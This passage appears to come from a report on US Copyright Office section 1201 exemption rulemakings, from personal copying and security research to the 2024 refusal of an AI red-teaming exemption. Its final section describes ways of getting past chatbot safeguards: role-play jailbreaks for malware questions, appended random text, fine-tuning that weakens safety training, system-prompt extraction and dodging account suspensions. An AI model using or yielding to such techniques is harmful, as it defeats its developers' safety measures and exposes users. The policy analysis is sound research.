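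Researchers also complained that someone at a different university could use an existing collection only to collaborate on a project or check its results, so anyone with a new question had to build the collection again. In 2024 the Register recommended letting researchers at other nonprofit institutions of higher education use a collection for their own independent work. These researchers would connect securely with verified credentials and would not receive a copy. She also revised the provisions on security and on viewing the works.

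The Office's October 2026 remark on AI training data therefore helps only university laboratories that can meet these conditions, which are among the most detailed in any exemption. The conditions work because an identifiable institution holds the only copy its researchers use, which is no longer true of a model once its developer releases the weights.

### Copies for personal use

The request to copy films for personal use has failed more persistently than any other. DVDs attracted more comments than any other subject in 2000. In 2003, people told the Office that discs were fragile, that they wanted backups in case of theft while travelling, and that some titles were out of print. The Register found that they had not proved that discs were fragile or, more importantly, that making a backup was lawful.

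She gave a similar answer to people who wanted to move films, music or ebooks from one device to another, known as space-shifting, because they had not persuaded her that it was a noninfringing use. Her reasoning was different for people who wanted to play DVDs on Linux computers. Watching a film one has bought doesn't infringe copyright, but they could buy a DVD player, so she regarded the problem as one of preference and inconvenience. She weighed the small benefit of an exemption against the risk that it would lead to piracy and make studios less willing to release films on DVD.

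The Librarian also refused every later request for space-shifting. In 2012, 2015 and 2018 the Register was still unwilling to treat the practice as fair use without support from the courts. But filmmakers and teachers won permission to break the same encryption on the same discs, because quoting a short clip to comment on it is a textbook fair use, unlike copying a whole film for convenience.

Libraries may preserve old video games and let people play them on their premises. In 2021 and 2024 they asked to give researchers remote access. The Register worried that people would play the games for fun and that this would hurt the market for reissued classics. Game companies had already pointed to that market in 2006, in their comments on the Internet Archive's petition. The difficulty here was limiting access to the people the exemption was meant for.

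### Who takes part

At a Copyright Office roundtable in May 2016, participants discussed a process that had drawn 40,000 written comments. *1201 roundtable, evidentiary and procedural issues in rulemaking process* (Tushnet, 2016) records what Tushnet said there for the Organization for Transformative Works, a group that supports fan-made art and video. She estimated the work involved at 500 to 600 hours.

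The fullest study of participants comes from the NYU Engelberg Center, where Weinberg examined the 2024 cycle. He identified 96 participants, and his appendix lists 78 for exemptions and 18 against. Fourteen of the opponents were trade associations, and all but two opponents had a direct financial stake in the outcome. Most supporters were nonprofit groups, academics and individuals with no such stake, often with free help from students and teachers in law school clinics. Seven clinics took part.

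We can't conclude from these numbers that supporters have the upper hand, because a single trade association may speak for hundreds of companies and can usually pay its lawyers. Weinberg's better evidence is the work it takes to keep a single exemption. In 2010, documentary makers first won permission to use clips from DVDs. Between then and 2021, more than 70 companies, organisations and individuals filed over 1,200 pages of comments about the exemption. Nobody opposed its renewal in 2024, after more than a decade of work.

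People without that stamina tend to lose. In the 2021 cycle, the sports streaming company FloSports petitioned for an exemption to record livestreams, then filed nothing in the comment rounds. The Free Software Foundation supported the request with a statement signed by 230 people, but the Register found the proposed class "insufficiently clear" and did not investigate further. An exemption that let disabled gamers use alternative controllers and other input methods expired in 2024 because nobody petitioned to renew it.

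Weinberg also asked what copyright owners gain from the ban. He found 34 lawsuits from the previous three-year period that included a claim under it, and judged that 12 had a reasonable connection to its purpose. All 12 also alleged ordinary copyright infringement, so the plaintiffs could have sued anyway. This is good evidence that the ban adds little in court, but weaker evidence that it does nothing, because a count of lawsuits misses anyone the ban deterred. Weinberg himself petitioned for the 3D printer exemption, and he wants Congress to repeal or narrow the ban.

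### Who prevails

Herman and Gandy (2006), in *Catch 1201*, tried to measure how the Register reasoned in the first two cycles. The proceedings produced more than 900 documents, of which they set aside 465 that were a page or less and sorted the remaining 466 by author. Because the statute left many of the rules open, they then searched for arguments about what Congress had intended, and coded 110 documents by hand. Of these, 60 supported exemptions and 41 opposed them.

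Supporters and opponents mostly made different arguments. Supporters argued in 50 of their 60 documents that Congress had meant to preserve fair use. Opponents focused on procedure, arguing in 33 of their 41 documents that supporters had failed to prove their case. Supporters argued in only six of their documents that they had met their burden of proof.

Herman and Gandy then divided the Register's and Librarian's final documents into 99 sections. Of these, 57 contained the argument that supporters had failed to meet their burden of proof, and 37 contained the argument that a point supporters raised did not belong in this proceeding. The intention to preserve fair use appeared in 13. They concluded that the Register had created a forum hostile to people with lawful uses.

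The figures fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler one. Many early supporters filed poor petitions, which a fair official would also have criticized, and a count of arguments cannot distinguish that criticism from bias. Herman and Gandy checked a random sample of 50 of the short submissions they had excluded. Only 11 mentioned fair use, while 36 complained about the encryption on DVDs.

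Herman and Gandy's comparison of two decisions from 2003 is more telling. Blind readers wanted to unlock ebooks so that software could read them aloud. Publishers replied that anyone could scan the printed copies. The Register rejected this because scanning takes resources and many books would never be scanned. Online film critics wanted to quote interviews and outtakes found only on DVDs. She told them they could make analogue copies and digitise those, and she refused the exemption. Both groups had a slower and more expensive way around the lock. The blind readers' need was more serious, and Herman and Gandy suspected that this had influenced her, although she insisted at the time that she could not define a class by its users.

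The difference in resources was plain in the hearings. People with no declared affiliation wrote more of the documents than any other group, but only 4% of their contributions were live testimony, compared with 46% for media companies. Herman and Gandy blamed travel costs for some of this gap, and hearings have since moved online, which removes those costs.

NTIA has often taken the petitioners' side. In 2000 it proposed an exemption for people who had lawfully acquired a work, and the Register rejected it as beyond the Librarian's power. In 2003 NTIA took no position on particular exemptions, but it objected that the Register was asking for more proof than Congress required, because she looked for a "substantial" adverse effect and the statute says only "adversely affected". She replied that "substantial" meant only that the evidence must have substance. NTIA also argued that year that the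 user or the intended use would sometimes be critical to defining a class, a position she adopted in 2006. The two agencies disagreed about phone unlocking in 2012 and commercial repair in 2024, though the Register wrote in 2024 that they agreed on many issues. No one seems to have published a full count of their disagreements over the nine cycles.

The Librarian has overruled the Register only once, according to the NYU Engelberg Center. In 2010, the Register recommended against an exemption that would let blind people use text-to-speech software with locked ebooks, but the Librarian granted it.

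### The Office's defence

Copyright owners have said for years that the process works, and the Copyright Office defended it in a 2017 policy study. The Office concluded that the basic structure of section 1201 was sound and that petitioners should continue to supply the evidence, since they usually know most about their own uses. It also accepted some of the criticism, introducing streamlined renewal and asking Congress for permanent exemptions for several uses, including assistive technology for blind readers and phone unlocking. Smith, testifying to the Senate for the Office in 2020, said the changes had significantly eased the burden on everyone involved.

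The record supports her on renewals. Before 2018, a petitioner could lose an exemption by failing to prove the same facts again, as the critics of filtering software did. Since then, the Register has recommended renewing nearly every exemption that someone asked her to renew. The reforms helped people with new requests much less.

The Office also says that refusing an exemption is not a judgment on whether the activity is worthwhile. The Register said so in 2000, writing that many eloquent policy arguments belonged before Congress, and again in 2024. That is a fair description of the Register's legal powers. Herman and Gandy objected that Congress had created the rulemaking to deal with those concerns, so Congress and the Office were sending petitioners back and forth, each regarding the problem as the other's.

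Blind readers have the strongest grounds for that complaint. Reid, who has represented them, told the Senate that since 2003 they had repeatedly had to seek permission to have ebooks read aloud. The Office agrees that they should not have to, and in 2024, when the Librarian granted them an exemption for the eighth time, the Register was still urging Congress to make it permanent. The Library Copyright Alliance (2016) also looked to Congress for reform. Its members had by then taken part in every cycle and supported repeated attempts to amend the law.

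## How did the process treat security research and safety objections?

Among those who petition for exemptions, security researchers do the work most like red-teaming. They look for flaws in companies' products and often have to break a digital lock to find them. Their petitions brought safety agencies into a copyright proceeding, because a flaw in a car or a pacemaker can kill someone.

### The exceptions Congress wrote

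Section 1201 has seven permanent exceptions, which Smith listed in her 2020 testimony. Three of them cover technical research, and nobody has to petition for or renew them.

The exception for reverse engineering lets someone with the right to use a program break its lock, but only to learn what another program needs in order to work with it. This makes the exception of little use to someone looking for flaws.

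The exception for encryption research covers people who study weaknesses in encryption, provided they obtained the encrypted work lawfully and first tried in good faith to get permission. A court would also consider whether they were trained or employed in the field, how they published their findings and whether they told the copyright owner. The exception doesn't cover research on the many software flaws that have nothing to do with encryption, and a self-taught researcher can't know beforehand whether a judge will think her qualified.

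The exception for security testing, which looks more promising, lets a person test a computer, system or network for flaws with the permission of its owner or operator. But a court would consider whether she used the results solely to promote the security of that owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer. Someone who buys one insulin pump, finds a flaw and publishes a warning to everyone who wears that model has arguably done neither. She would also lose the exception if her testing broke another law, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

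These exceptions did little to reassure researchers. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to remove the inaudible watermarks it planned to use against piracy. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues defeated several of them. They turned down the prize money, which required confidentiality, and planned to present their methods at a conference in April 2001. A recording industry lawyer wrote to warn Felten that publishing could expose his team to legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper.

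The industry then said it had never meant to sue. Felten's group asked a federal court to confirm their right to publish, and presented the paper at another conference that August. A judge dismissed the case in November because nobody was threatening them any longer. The letter delayed the paper by only a few months, but no court decided whether the law protected this kind of research, so the next researcher to receive such a letter still wouldn't know.

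### From compact discs to cars

Felten later petitioned for an exemption. In 2005 Sony BMG was selling music CDs that installed hidden anti-copying software on customers' computers and left those computers open to attack. Felten and his student Alex Halderman found security problems in the software but held back their findings for several weeks while they consulted lawyers, and during that time another researcher exposed the software.

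The Register was unsure whether the statutory exception for security testing applied to locks on music. In 2006 the Librarian therefore exempted the testing of CDs whose access controls created security flaws. By 2010 that exemption was gone, and a new one covered PC video games, some of which used copy protection that had raised similar concerns. The 2012 list had no exemption for security research.

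Both exemptions followed suspicions about particular products. Much of security research is finding flaws that nobody yet suspects, and a researcher doing that work would have found it hard to build the same kind of record.

The petitions for the 2015 cycle were far more ambitious. Academic researchers asked for permission to examine software on every kind of device. The Center for Democracy & Technology later cited one of them, Matthew Green, on the many locks and systems involved (CDT, 2016). EFF asked for an exemption for vehicles, and a coalition of patients and researchers asked for one for implanted medical devices.

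In its filing, EFF (2015) cited a fatal accident that a jury blamed in 2013 on a defect causing unintended acceleration. Independent researchers had also found errors that would let a remote attacker take control of a vehicle, and had written a patch. The National Science Foundation, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency had all funded such research, even though a law enforced by another part of the government made it risky.

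Carmakers, John Deere, the medical device association AdvaMed and several other groups opposed the petitions. They argued that the petitioners had not shown the research to be noninfringing, that the permanent exceptions were enough, and that manufacturers often authorised outside research anyway. They also feared that criminals would use what researchers published. If there had to be an exemption, they wanted it to require researchers to report flaws to the manufacturer first, so that the manufacturer had time to fix them.

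The Register sided with the researchers on the main points, finding that the permanent exceptions were inadequate and that access controls had hindered legitimate research. In the introduction to her recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office said the security testing exception did not seem "sufficiently robust" for a world of connected devices. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had told a hearing about academics who had to "do some breaking" to find security holes but did not want to break the law.

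Because most of the evidence concerned consumer products, the Register of Copyrights was unwilling to extend the security research exemption to nuclear power plants and air traffic control. In the final rule, the Librarian of Congress adopted an exemption for three groups of machines: devices designed mainly for individual consumers, including voting machines; motor vehicles; and implanted medical devices and their personal monitors (Federal Register, 2015).

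### What counts as good faith

The 2015 exemption relied on conditions, most of them in a definition of "good-faith security research". It did not require researchers to register, hold a qualification or ask anyone's permission.

The researcher had to work on a "lawfully acquired device or machine", so she could take apart the software in a car she had bought but could not break into a neighbour's.

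A researcher had to be accessing the program "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. That excludes mixed motives, which researchers often have. Copying the software to build a rival product would clearly fall outside the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a researcher who looks for security flaws and also wants to know whether the software treats its users fairly. AI researchers faced a version of this problem in 2024.

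The research had to take place in a "controlled environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", such as a closed track rather than a motorway for testing a car's brakes. The rule for medical devices was stricter. At the suggestion of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it barred researchers from studying a device that a patient was using or would later use.

The researcher had to use her findings "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of device or its users, so she could publish them if safety was her main reason. The Register chose this wording instead of the disclosure rule that manufacturers wanted because, although she supported responsible disclosure, people disagreed so much about what it required that she did not think a copyright rulemaking could settle the matter. The wording is also looser than that of the permanent exception, under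 which a court asks whether the results were used "solely" to protect the owner or operator.

She also had to keep the information in a way that did not facilitate copyright infringement. Finally, she could not violate "any applicable law", including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so if her testing breached some unrelated regulation, she might face a claim under section 1201 as well.

These conditions mostly govern researchers' conduct and barely address their credentials, which suits a field where amateurs find serious flaws. Researchers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and a court would review that judgment only if somebody sued.

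### Objections from other agencies

Until 2015, safety and environmental concerns had played little part in the rulemaking. That year EFF also asked for an exemption to let owners diagnose, repair and modify their vehicles. Manufacturers objected that owners would disable pollution controls and make cars dangerous. On 12 May the Copyright Office wrote to tell the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the FDA about the proceeding. According to the Office's list of correspondence, their replies arrived between July and September, after the public hearings had ended.

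EPA was the most hostile, urging the Register to refuse the exemption. Its enforcement work suggested that most people who altered engine software wanted more power or better fuel economy. Such changes often increase emissions, which would violate the Clean Air Act. That law already banned tampering, but EPA wrote that it could curb the practice "more effectively" if breaking the locks also remained illegal under copyright law.

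The Department of Transportation worried that modified vehicles could endanger people in other cars, pedestrians and cyclists as well as their own drivers. Its letter also revealed a gap in its powers. The federal ban on tampering with safety equipment applied to manufacturers, distributors, dealers and repair businesses, but not to individual owners, and it did not cover many safety-critical functions controlled by software. The department also feared that independent security researchers might not appreciate how their work could affect safety, or how hard it could be to deliver a fix.

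California's air quality regulator wrote without being invited to. It expected emissions programmes across the country to rely increasingly on software locks and doubted that repairers needed to break them.

The FDA had reservations about research on medical devices and about a separate request from patients who wanted to read the data from their own implants. It was concerned about the privacy of health information and asked the Office to make clear that an exemption did not override other agencies' rules. Opponents added that frequent requests for data could drain an implant's battery. The patients' coalition answered that the exemption could be limited to receiving signals the device was already sending, and the Register recommended the exemption with that limit. The FDA also warned that people might use unsuitable materials in 3D printers to make medical devices. In response, the Register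 excluded printers that produced regulated goods.

Another dispute in the vehicle case was about people unknowingly buying modified cars. EFF suggested that manufacturers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if someone alters the file, so that a repair shop could compare a car's software with the original. Carmakers replied that this would be a massive undertaking and that a moderately skilled hacker could make the car report the right code anyway.

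NTIA (2015) answered the agencies in a letter dated 18 September. It sympathised with their concerns but did not think these justified refusing the exemption, since the concerns had "at best a very tenuous nexus to copyright protection". NTIA expected the responsible regulators to keep enforcing their own laws, and proposed a clause stating that the exemption was no defence under those laws.

The Register agreed with much of this but also gave weight to the agencies' concerns. According to her recommendation from the U.S. Copyright Office, the first four statutory factors were neutral or favoured the vehicle exemption, while the safety and environmental concerns counted against it under the fifth, which is open-ended. She rejected as speculative the manufacturers' claim that the exemption would damage public trust in vehicles. She recommended that the Librarian grant the exemption with conditions.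 Owners had to do the work themselves, and they could not break any other law or touch software designed mainly for entertainment or telematics (the car's data connection to the outside world).

She also recommended delaying the vehicle exemption and most of the security research exemption for twelve months, to give other agencies time to prepare. NTIA doubted that a delay would help and asked her to keep any delay short. She recommended no delay for voting machines, because nobody had given a reason to wait. The delay used up a third of the exemptions' term. Public Knowledge (2015), an advocacy group, collected criticism from people who found limits like these burdensome and confusing.

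### Volkswagen

On the day NTIA signed its letter, EPA accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. In response, EFF argued that the ban had protected the cheating software from scrutiny by independent researchers, and that EPA had been asking the Copyright Office to keep that protection in place. EFF also pointed out that refusing the exemption would block many lawful changes, including some that reduce emissions.

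The scandal damaged EPA's argument, which assumed that manufacturers' locked software obeyed the law. In this case the manufacturer itself was breaking the law, on a scale no individual tinkerer could match.

The Volkswagen case is weaker evidence that an exemption would have exposed the fraud sooner. Engineers at West Virginia University had found the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading the code. EPA did not need an exemption either, because section 1201 has a permanent exception for government investigations, as the Register noted in her recommendation. Section 1201 did keep out independent researchers, but nobody knows whether one of them would have looked at a Volkswagen engine controller or recognised the cheating code.

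Critics of EPA also objected to its reliance on copyright law. Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop* argued that if the government wanted to ban tinkering with car software, Congress should hold a public debate and pass a law on that subject. The Register similarly wrote in 2015 that Congress or the responsible agencies would be better placed to debate many of the issues before her.

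### Leaving safety to other regulators

In a 2017 notice, the U.S. Copyright Office said that agencies, consumers and businesses had had time to react, and that it did not expect to recommend further delays except in "a grave or unusual situation". It removed the twelve-month condition as a technical change.

The Librarian then relaxed the security research exemption itself, dropping the list of permitted devices in 2018 so that a researcher could test any lawfully acquired machine. The Librarian also extended the exemption to computers and networks that the researcher did not own, if the owner or operator agreed. This removed the blanket exclusion of industrial systems, though a researcher would still need a power company's consent to test its equipment. The Librarian deleted the word "controlled" from the condition about the testing environment, but the researcher still had to design that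 environment to avoid harm. In the same year, the Librarian removed the restriction on 3D printers that made regulated goods.

Researchers also wanted to remove the condition that they obey every other law. They failed in 2018 and succeeded in 2021. The exemption now states that they may still be liable under other laws, but breaking one no longer removes their protection under section 1201. NTIA had suggested a similar clause for vehicles in 2015.

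By 2021 the Register had also adopted a general answer to safety objections. She wrote that the Office "generally does not consider other regulatory schemes" because the proceeding is about copyright. She repeated this in 2024, when manufacturers argued that medical device repair undermined the FDA's standards. The Federal Register (2024) records her reply that an exemption does not excuse anyone from complying with other laws. The FDA had also become less worried, telling the Office in 2021 that it did not share the view that allowing such repairs would necessarily endanger the cybersecurity of medical devices.

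Under this approach, petitioners no longer need to disprove every accident an opponent can imagine, and the Register doesn't have to judge brake systems or infusion pumps. But the approach depends on another regulator being able to act. The Department of Transportation said in 2015 that it had no power over individual owners, and an exemption that defers to its rules does nothing about conduct those rules don't cover. The same approach would be much harder to defend for modified AI models if no agency had authority over the harms opponents feared.

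### What happened afterwards

In 2017 three professors, Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and Nadia Heninger, told the Office that they relied on the exemption for their own work. They also described a conference where thousands of people tested electronic voting machines and found ways to manipulate election results, which they reported to election officials. The professors were petitioning to renew the exemption, so they had a reason to stress its value. Still, holding such an event openly would have been much riskier before 2015.

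Some former opponents came to support the exemptions. The Motor & Equipment Manufacturers Association, which represents parts suppliers, had opposed any exemption affecting vehicle software in 2015. Two years later it supported renewing the exemptions for both repair and security research, saying that they balanced competition and innovation against safety and environmental compliance. Its members sell parts to independent repairers, so it may have had commercial reasons too. BSA, a software trade group, had opposed the research exemption but now supported it because of its conditions, particularly those on the testing environment and the use of results.

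Nobody opposed renewing the security research exemption in 2017 or 2024, and in 2020 the U.S. Copyright Office received no comments disputing the need for any existing exemption. In October 2026 the Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewal again. Manufacturers follow these proceedings closely and will work hard against an exemption they dislike, as AdvaMed's campaign against medical device repair shows. If research under the security exemption had injured someone, manufacturers would have had a strong reason to submit the evidence. The lack of opposition therefore suggests that the research has not caused injuries, though it can't rule out harms that no one traced to a researcher's work.

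It is harder to say how much research the law had been preventing. In 2016 a working group convened by NTIA surveyed about 400 security researchers, and 60% of them named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. This suggests that legal threats matter, but the survey asked about legal action in general. Researchers may be just as afraid of hacking charges or breach of contract claims, which a copyright exemption doesn't prevent. Respondents were also describing what might deter them, which is weaker evidence than projects they had abandoned. NTIA (2024) considers the rulemaking records "replete with examples" of access controls misused for purposes unrelated to copyright, including by software vendors resisting research into flaws. Those records come mostly from people seeking exemptions, so they can't show how common such misuse is.

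Some important research went ahead despite the ban. Charlie Miller testified at the 2015 hearings about ways to control vehicles remotely over the internet. That July, before the Librarian adopted any exemption for cars, he and Chris Valasek showed they could take over a Jeep from miles away, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Vehicle security research has grown since then, but that demonstration, or companies starting to pay for reports of flaws, may have contributed as much as the exemption did. No one seems to have compared the amount of research before and after the exemption lifted the ban in 2016.

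The pollution that EPA feared occurred. In 2020 the agency estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. The ban on breaking vehicle locks was in full force for most of that period, and the exemption has never covered changes that violate the Clean Air Act. Many of those owners used tuning devices that companies sold for the purpose, and EPA mainly used the Clean Air Act to take action against the sellers.

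## Why was an exemption for AI red-teaming refused in 2024?

AI researchers asked for an exemption similar to the one for security research, which was then about eight years old. Their work resembles security research, but much of what they look for, such as racial bias or hate speech in a chatbot's answers, is not a security flaw in the usual sense. The Register agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She recommended refusing the exemption anyway, because she concluded that section 1201 was not what hindered their work. The Library of Congress (2024) followed her advice.

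### From bias to trustworthiness

The request began in 2023, when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to break the access controls on "copyrighted generative AI models, solely for the purpose of researching biases". Generative models produce text, images or other content. A bias researcher might ask one to write references for two job candidates who differ only in their names, then compare the results. Weiss wanted safeguards against misuse of the exemption but did not draft any wording. He filed nothing in the first round of comments and did not attend the hearing.

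Other supporters made most of the case for the exemption and wanted it to be much broader. They included HackerOne, a company that works with outside researchers to test its customers' systems; the Hacking Policy Council, a group founded by Harley Geiger; and OpenPolicy, a policy company. They asked the Office to cover research into discrimination, sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs, and to include non-generative AI systems such as facial recognition. Weiss endorsed their version in his reply.

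The Council modelled its draft rule on the security research exemption. The Council first called the activity "alignment" research, then switched to "trustworthiness" research, the term preferred by a group of academics who had joined the case. Geiger said at the hearing that federal and international standards already defined trustworthiness. Those definitions include reliability, so he argued that a model that copies protected pictures against its developer's intentions also has a trustworthiness problem.

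Supporters needed a new exemption because they doubted that the old one covered this work. The Council gave the examples of manipulating a system into discriminating by race or gender, or into producing synthetic child abuse material. A chatbot that leaks its users' passwords has a security flaw, but one that gives worse financial advice to women probably does not, even though a tester may use the same techniques to find both problems. Josh Harguess of Cranium AI, an AI security company, told the Office that red-teaming can uncover both sorts of problem.

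Amit Elazari, who runs OpenPolicy, worried that the word "solely" in the security exemption might exclude researchers who earn a bounty for what they find. Geiger was less concerned because he recalled the Office making clear in 2021 that researchers could publish their findings or do the work as part of a job, so his group had kept the word in its draft. But that assurance was about researchers benefiting from security work, so it didn't help anyone whose purpose was to find something other than security flaws.

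The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section sided with the supporters in a letter of 15 April 2024. Geiger read parts of it aloud at a hearing two days later, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's transcript, *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). The prosecutors thought that the existing exemption covered many types of research on the security and integrity of AI models, but that it "may not be sufficiently broad" for research outside security. They believed that good-faith research on potentially harmful outputs should be exempt. Senator Mark Warner also wrote to the Office in May, and the Register said both letters stressed the value of research into AI trustworthiness and safety.

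The department's letter carried some weight because the unit that wrote it specialises in computer crime and might have been expected to worry about hackers abusing an exemption. But the decision depended on whether section 1201 was preventing the research, and the letter was weaker evidence of that than of the research's value.

### The opponents' case

Three groups of opponents filed comments. One was ACT, a trade association for app developers. The two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs filed jointly. The third group, calling itself Joint Creators, represented the film, music, video game and news industries.

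They all thought the request was too broad. Steven Englund, the lawyer for Joint Creators, argued that so many products now contained AI that the exemption would reach "any computer under the sun". People might use it to break the locks on video games with AI features, or on streaming services that use AI to recommend films. Geiger answered that several existing exemptions covered computer programs generally, and that his was narrower because it covered only those running AI systems.

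Michael Ayers, who represented the Blu-ray licensing body, raised the example of a disc player that uses AI to sharpen old films. He asked whether the exemption would let a researcher break the encryption on the player, and perhaps on the disc inside it, to test whether the player altered people's faces differently according to their race. Ayers meant this as a warning, but Geiger called it "a terrific example" of the research he hoped to permit. Geiger's answer was consistent, since such a study would be useful and need not infringe copyright. It also confirmed that the petition, which began with bias in chatbots, could now affect Blu-ray players.

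The opponents also complained that nobody had identified an access control researchers needed to break. David Taylor, speaking for the DVD licensing body, accepted that a password was an access control, but noted that nobody was proposing to guess passwords by brute force. He compared the tricks researchers use on chatbots to cheats in a video game, which change how a program behaves without giving anyone access to it. The opponents thought the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of service, which the Office had no power over.

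Geiger replied with a scenario in which a researcher studying discrimination opens an account with an AI service and tries prompts designed to get past its safeguards. The company notices and suspends her account. She returns with a new username, email address and credit card, and uses software to change the internet address she appears to connect from. In his view, she has now bypassed a measure that kept her from accessing copyrighted programs, including the user interface and the code that drives the algorithm. He wanted researchers who regained access this way to be free of liability under section 1201, but stressed that he was not asking the Office to stop companies from suspending accounts.

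The last main objection was that the Copyright Office was the wrong body to settle the matter, or at least that it was too soon. Federal agencies were already working on AI testing under a 2023 executive order, and the Office had not yet published any of its own study of AI and copyright. Morgan Reed, the president of ACT, agreed that bias testing was "pretty critical" but doubted that section 1201 was the right way to address it. He suggested that researchers contact the companies, and offered to help.

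Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT who spoke for the academics, said his lab had emailed a company about a planned project and never received an answer. Some companies had access programmes for researchers, but they chose who could join and, Geiger added, generally set rules about methods and disclosure. On timing, Longpre pointed out that ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier and that AI services now had hundreds of millions of users. On the choice of forum, Geiger argued convincingly that only this rulemaking, short of an act of Congress, could lift liability under section 1201, but he still had to prove that the liability was real.

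### Narrowing the request

The Register began by narrowing the request to what the evidence supported. She excluded non-generative AI because supporters had given no specific examples of section 1201 impeding research on it, and she excluded phones, televisions and other devices for the same reason. That left research on generative AI offered as an online service, where users never hold a copy of the software. These exclusions removed most of what had alarmed the film and disc industries.

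The Register of Copyrights was more receptive to the purpose of the research. She decided that the different harms it covered had enough in common to be considered together. Opponents had called "trustworthiness" a term without limits, but one study in the record had tested prompts in thirteen areas that OpenAI's rules prohibited, from malware and fraud to health advice, using nearly the same methods in each.

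The narrower request exposed a mistake in the Council's draft. The Council had copied the security exemption's condition about lawfully acquired devices and owners' permission. But the AI researchers had complained that companies would not give permission, so an exemption with this condition would have been useless to them.

NTIA supported the exemption and proposed dropping the condition. The Register had "significant reservations" about letting people break locks on computers they neither owned nor had a legal right to use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, she would have had to consider the risk of abuse and the cost to companies of answering large numbers of unauthorised requests, which might affect their ability to offer free or cheap services. She did not need to decide the issue because the petition failed on other grounds.

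She then asked whether the research would infringe copyright. She found that some of the programs in an online AI service were probably copyrighted, but that no one had settled whether the models themselves were. She also noted that a customer might never reach the model directly, because other programs can pass messages between them. If the researchers were using copyrighted works, all four fair-use factors would favour them. Supporters had argued that their papers provided information about a program's faults and did not replace the program, that they studied functional code and copied little of it, and that correcting the faults could make the product more valuable.

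### Whether anyone was breaking a lock

The supporters still had to show that section 1201 was the cause of their problem, meaning that without it they could lawfully access the programs they wanted to study. They had named three barriers, and the Register examined whether each was an access control and whether getting past it was circumvention, as the statute defines those terms.

She accepted that a system which checks passwords is a textbook access control, and that hacking past one could violate section 1201. But a suspended researcher who opens another account logs in with a valid password instead of hacking past the check. Most of the federal district courts to consider the point had held that using valid credentials without permission was not circumvention. Such use may well break the company's terms, but that is a matter of contract.

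The next barrier was the rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. Users get past it by waiting, rather than by supplying information as they would with a password. The Council had described waiting a little longer after each successive error message as circumvention, but the Register found that OpenAI's documentation taught customers to do this. The Council had also mentioned switching between internet addresses. The record on that was thin, but the Register cited a court that had rejected a similar claim because the website remained open to visitors who came by other routes.

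The third barrier supporters cited was the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful answers. These include filters on a user's prompts or the model's replies, hidden instructions that the company adds to each prompt, and further training that makes the model less likely to produce objectionable text. The Register did not think any of these controlled access to a work. Users do not have to supply anything special to get past them, and an almost infinite variety of prompts will produce an answer.

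The Register also did not think that researchers were circumventing the safeguards. They mainly used jailbreak prompts, which are worded to draw out answers that the model would normally withhold. One paper described a chatbot that refused a question about malware but answered when the researchers hid the question inside a role-play. The Register saw no evidence that the system had processed this prompt differently from any other. She thought the closest thing to traditional circumvention was a technique that adds seemingly random text to the end of a prompt, but she doubted that even this would qualify.

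The academics had also briefly mentioned fine-tuning, citing a study showing that it could weaken a model's safety training, sometimes unintentionally. The Register wrote that a section 1201 claim based on fine-tuning would face several difficulties, and that safety training was "unlikely to be an effective control" because so many prompts get through it and because fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

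NTIA agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreak prompts. Companies often give a model a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions about how to behave, and train the model not to reveal it. NTIA argued that tricking the model into disclosing this text was circumvention. The Register replied only that jailbreak prompting, as the record described it, was unlikely to fall under the law. Her general reasoning is weaker here because very few prompts will get a chatbot to recite its instructions, even though countless prompts will get an answer from it. The instructions are also a particular piece of writing that the company is trying to keep from the user. If a court holds that copyright protects a system prompt, NTIA's position could turn out to be the better one.

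### Evidence of research that did not happen

The supporters might still have won if they had shown that fear of section 1201 was stopping research, even if the fear was somewhat exaggerated. They offered several pieces of evidence, but the Register found the same weakness in all of them.

One team tested jailbreak prompts on popular chatbots. It left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main study, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. Suspension was an obstacle, but the researchers did not say that legal concerns stopped them from getting round it. They reported no trouble testing services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

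In another case, a researcher reported that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. The company then banned him twice and added a warning about "legal action" to its terms. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept his subscription fees, but there was no evidence that it had threatened him with a claim under section 1201.

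Longpre relied on an open letter, signed by more than 350 people, that described a fear of legal reprisal. Englund had searched it for any mention of section 1201 or circumvention and found none. Longpre replied that a letter from a whole community would not list statutes. He also testified that members of his laboratory had worried about liability if they tested a company's systems in violation of its terms or opened a new account after a suspension. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne added that testers hired by one company sometimes find a fault in another company's underlying model, and that there was concern about whether to report it.

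All of this suggests that researchers were nervous, but it doesn't show which law made them nervous. The academics had also acknowledged in their own published work that legal protection would not prevent companies from suspending accounts, and the Register quoted that passage against them. She accepted that supporters did not always need to show a threatening letter or a lawsuit. But she already doubted that section 1201 covered this research, so the lack of any concrete example mattered to her.

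NTIA gave the researchers' statements more credit. It argued that breaking a company's terms may bring a lighter penalty than violating section 1201, so someone willing to break the terms might still be deterred by the law. That is reasonable, and research that fear has prevented will leave few traces. But the supporters had the burden of proof, and they could have asked the letter's signatories whether any had dropped a project specifically because of section 1201.

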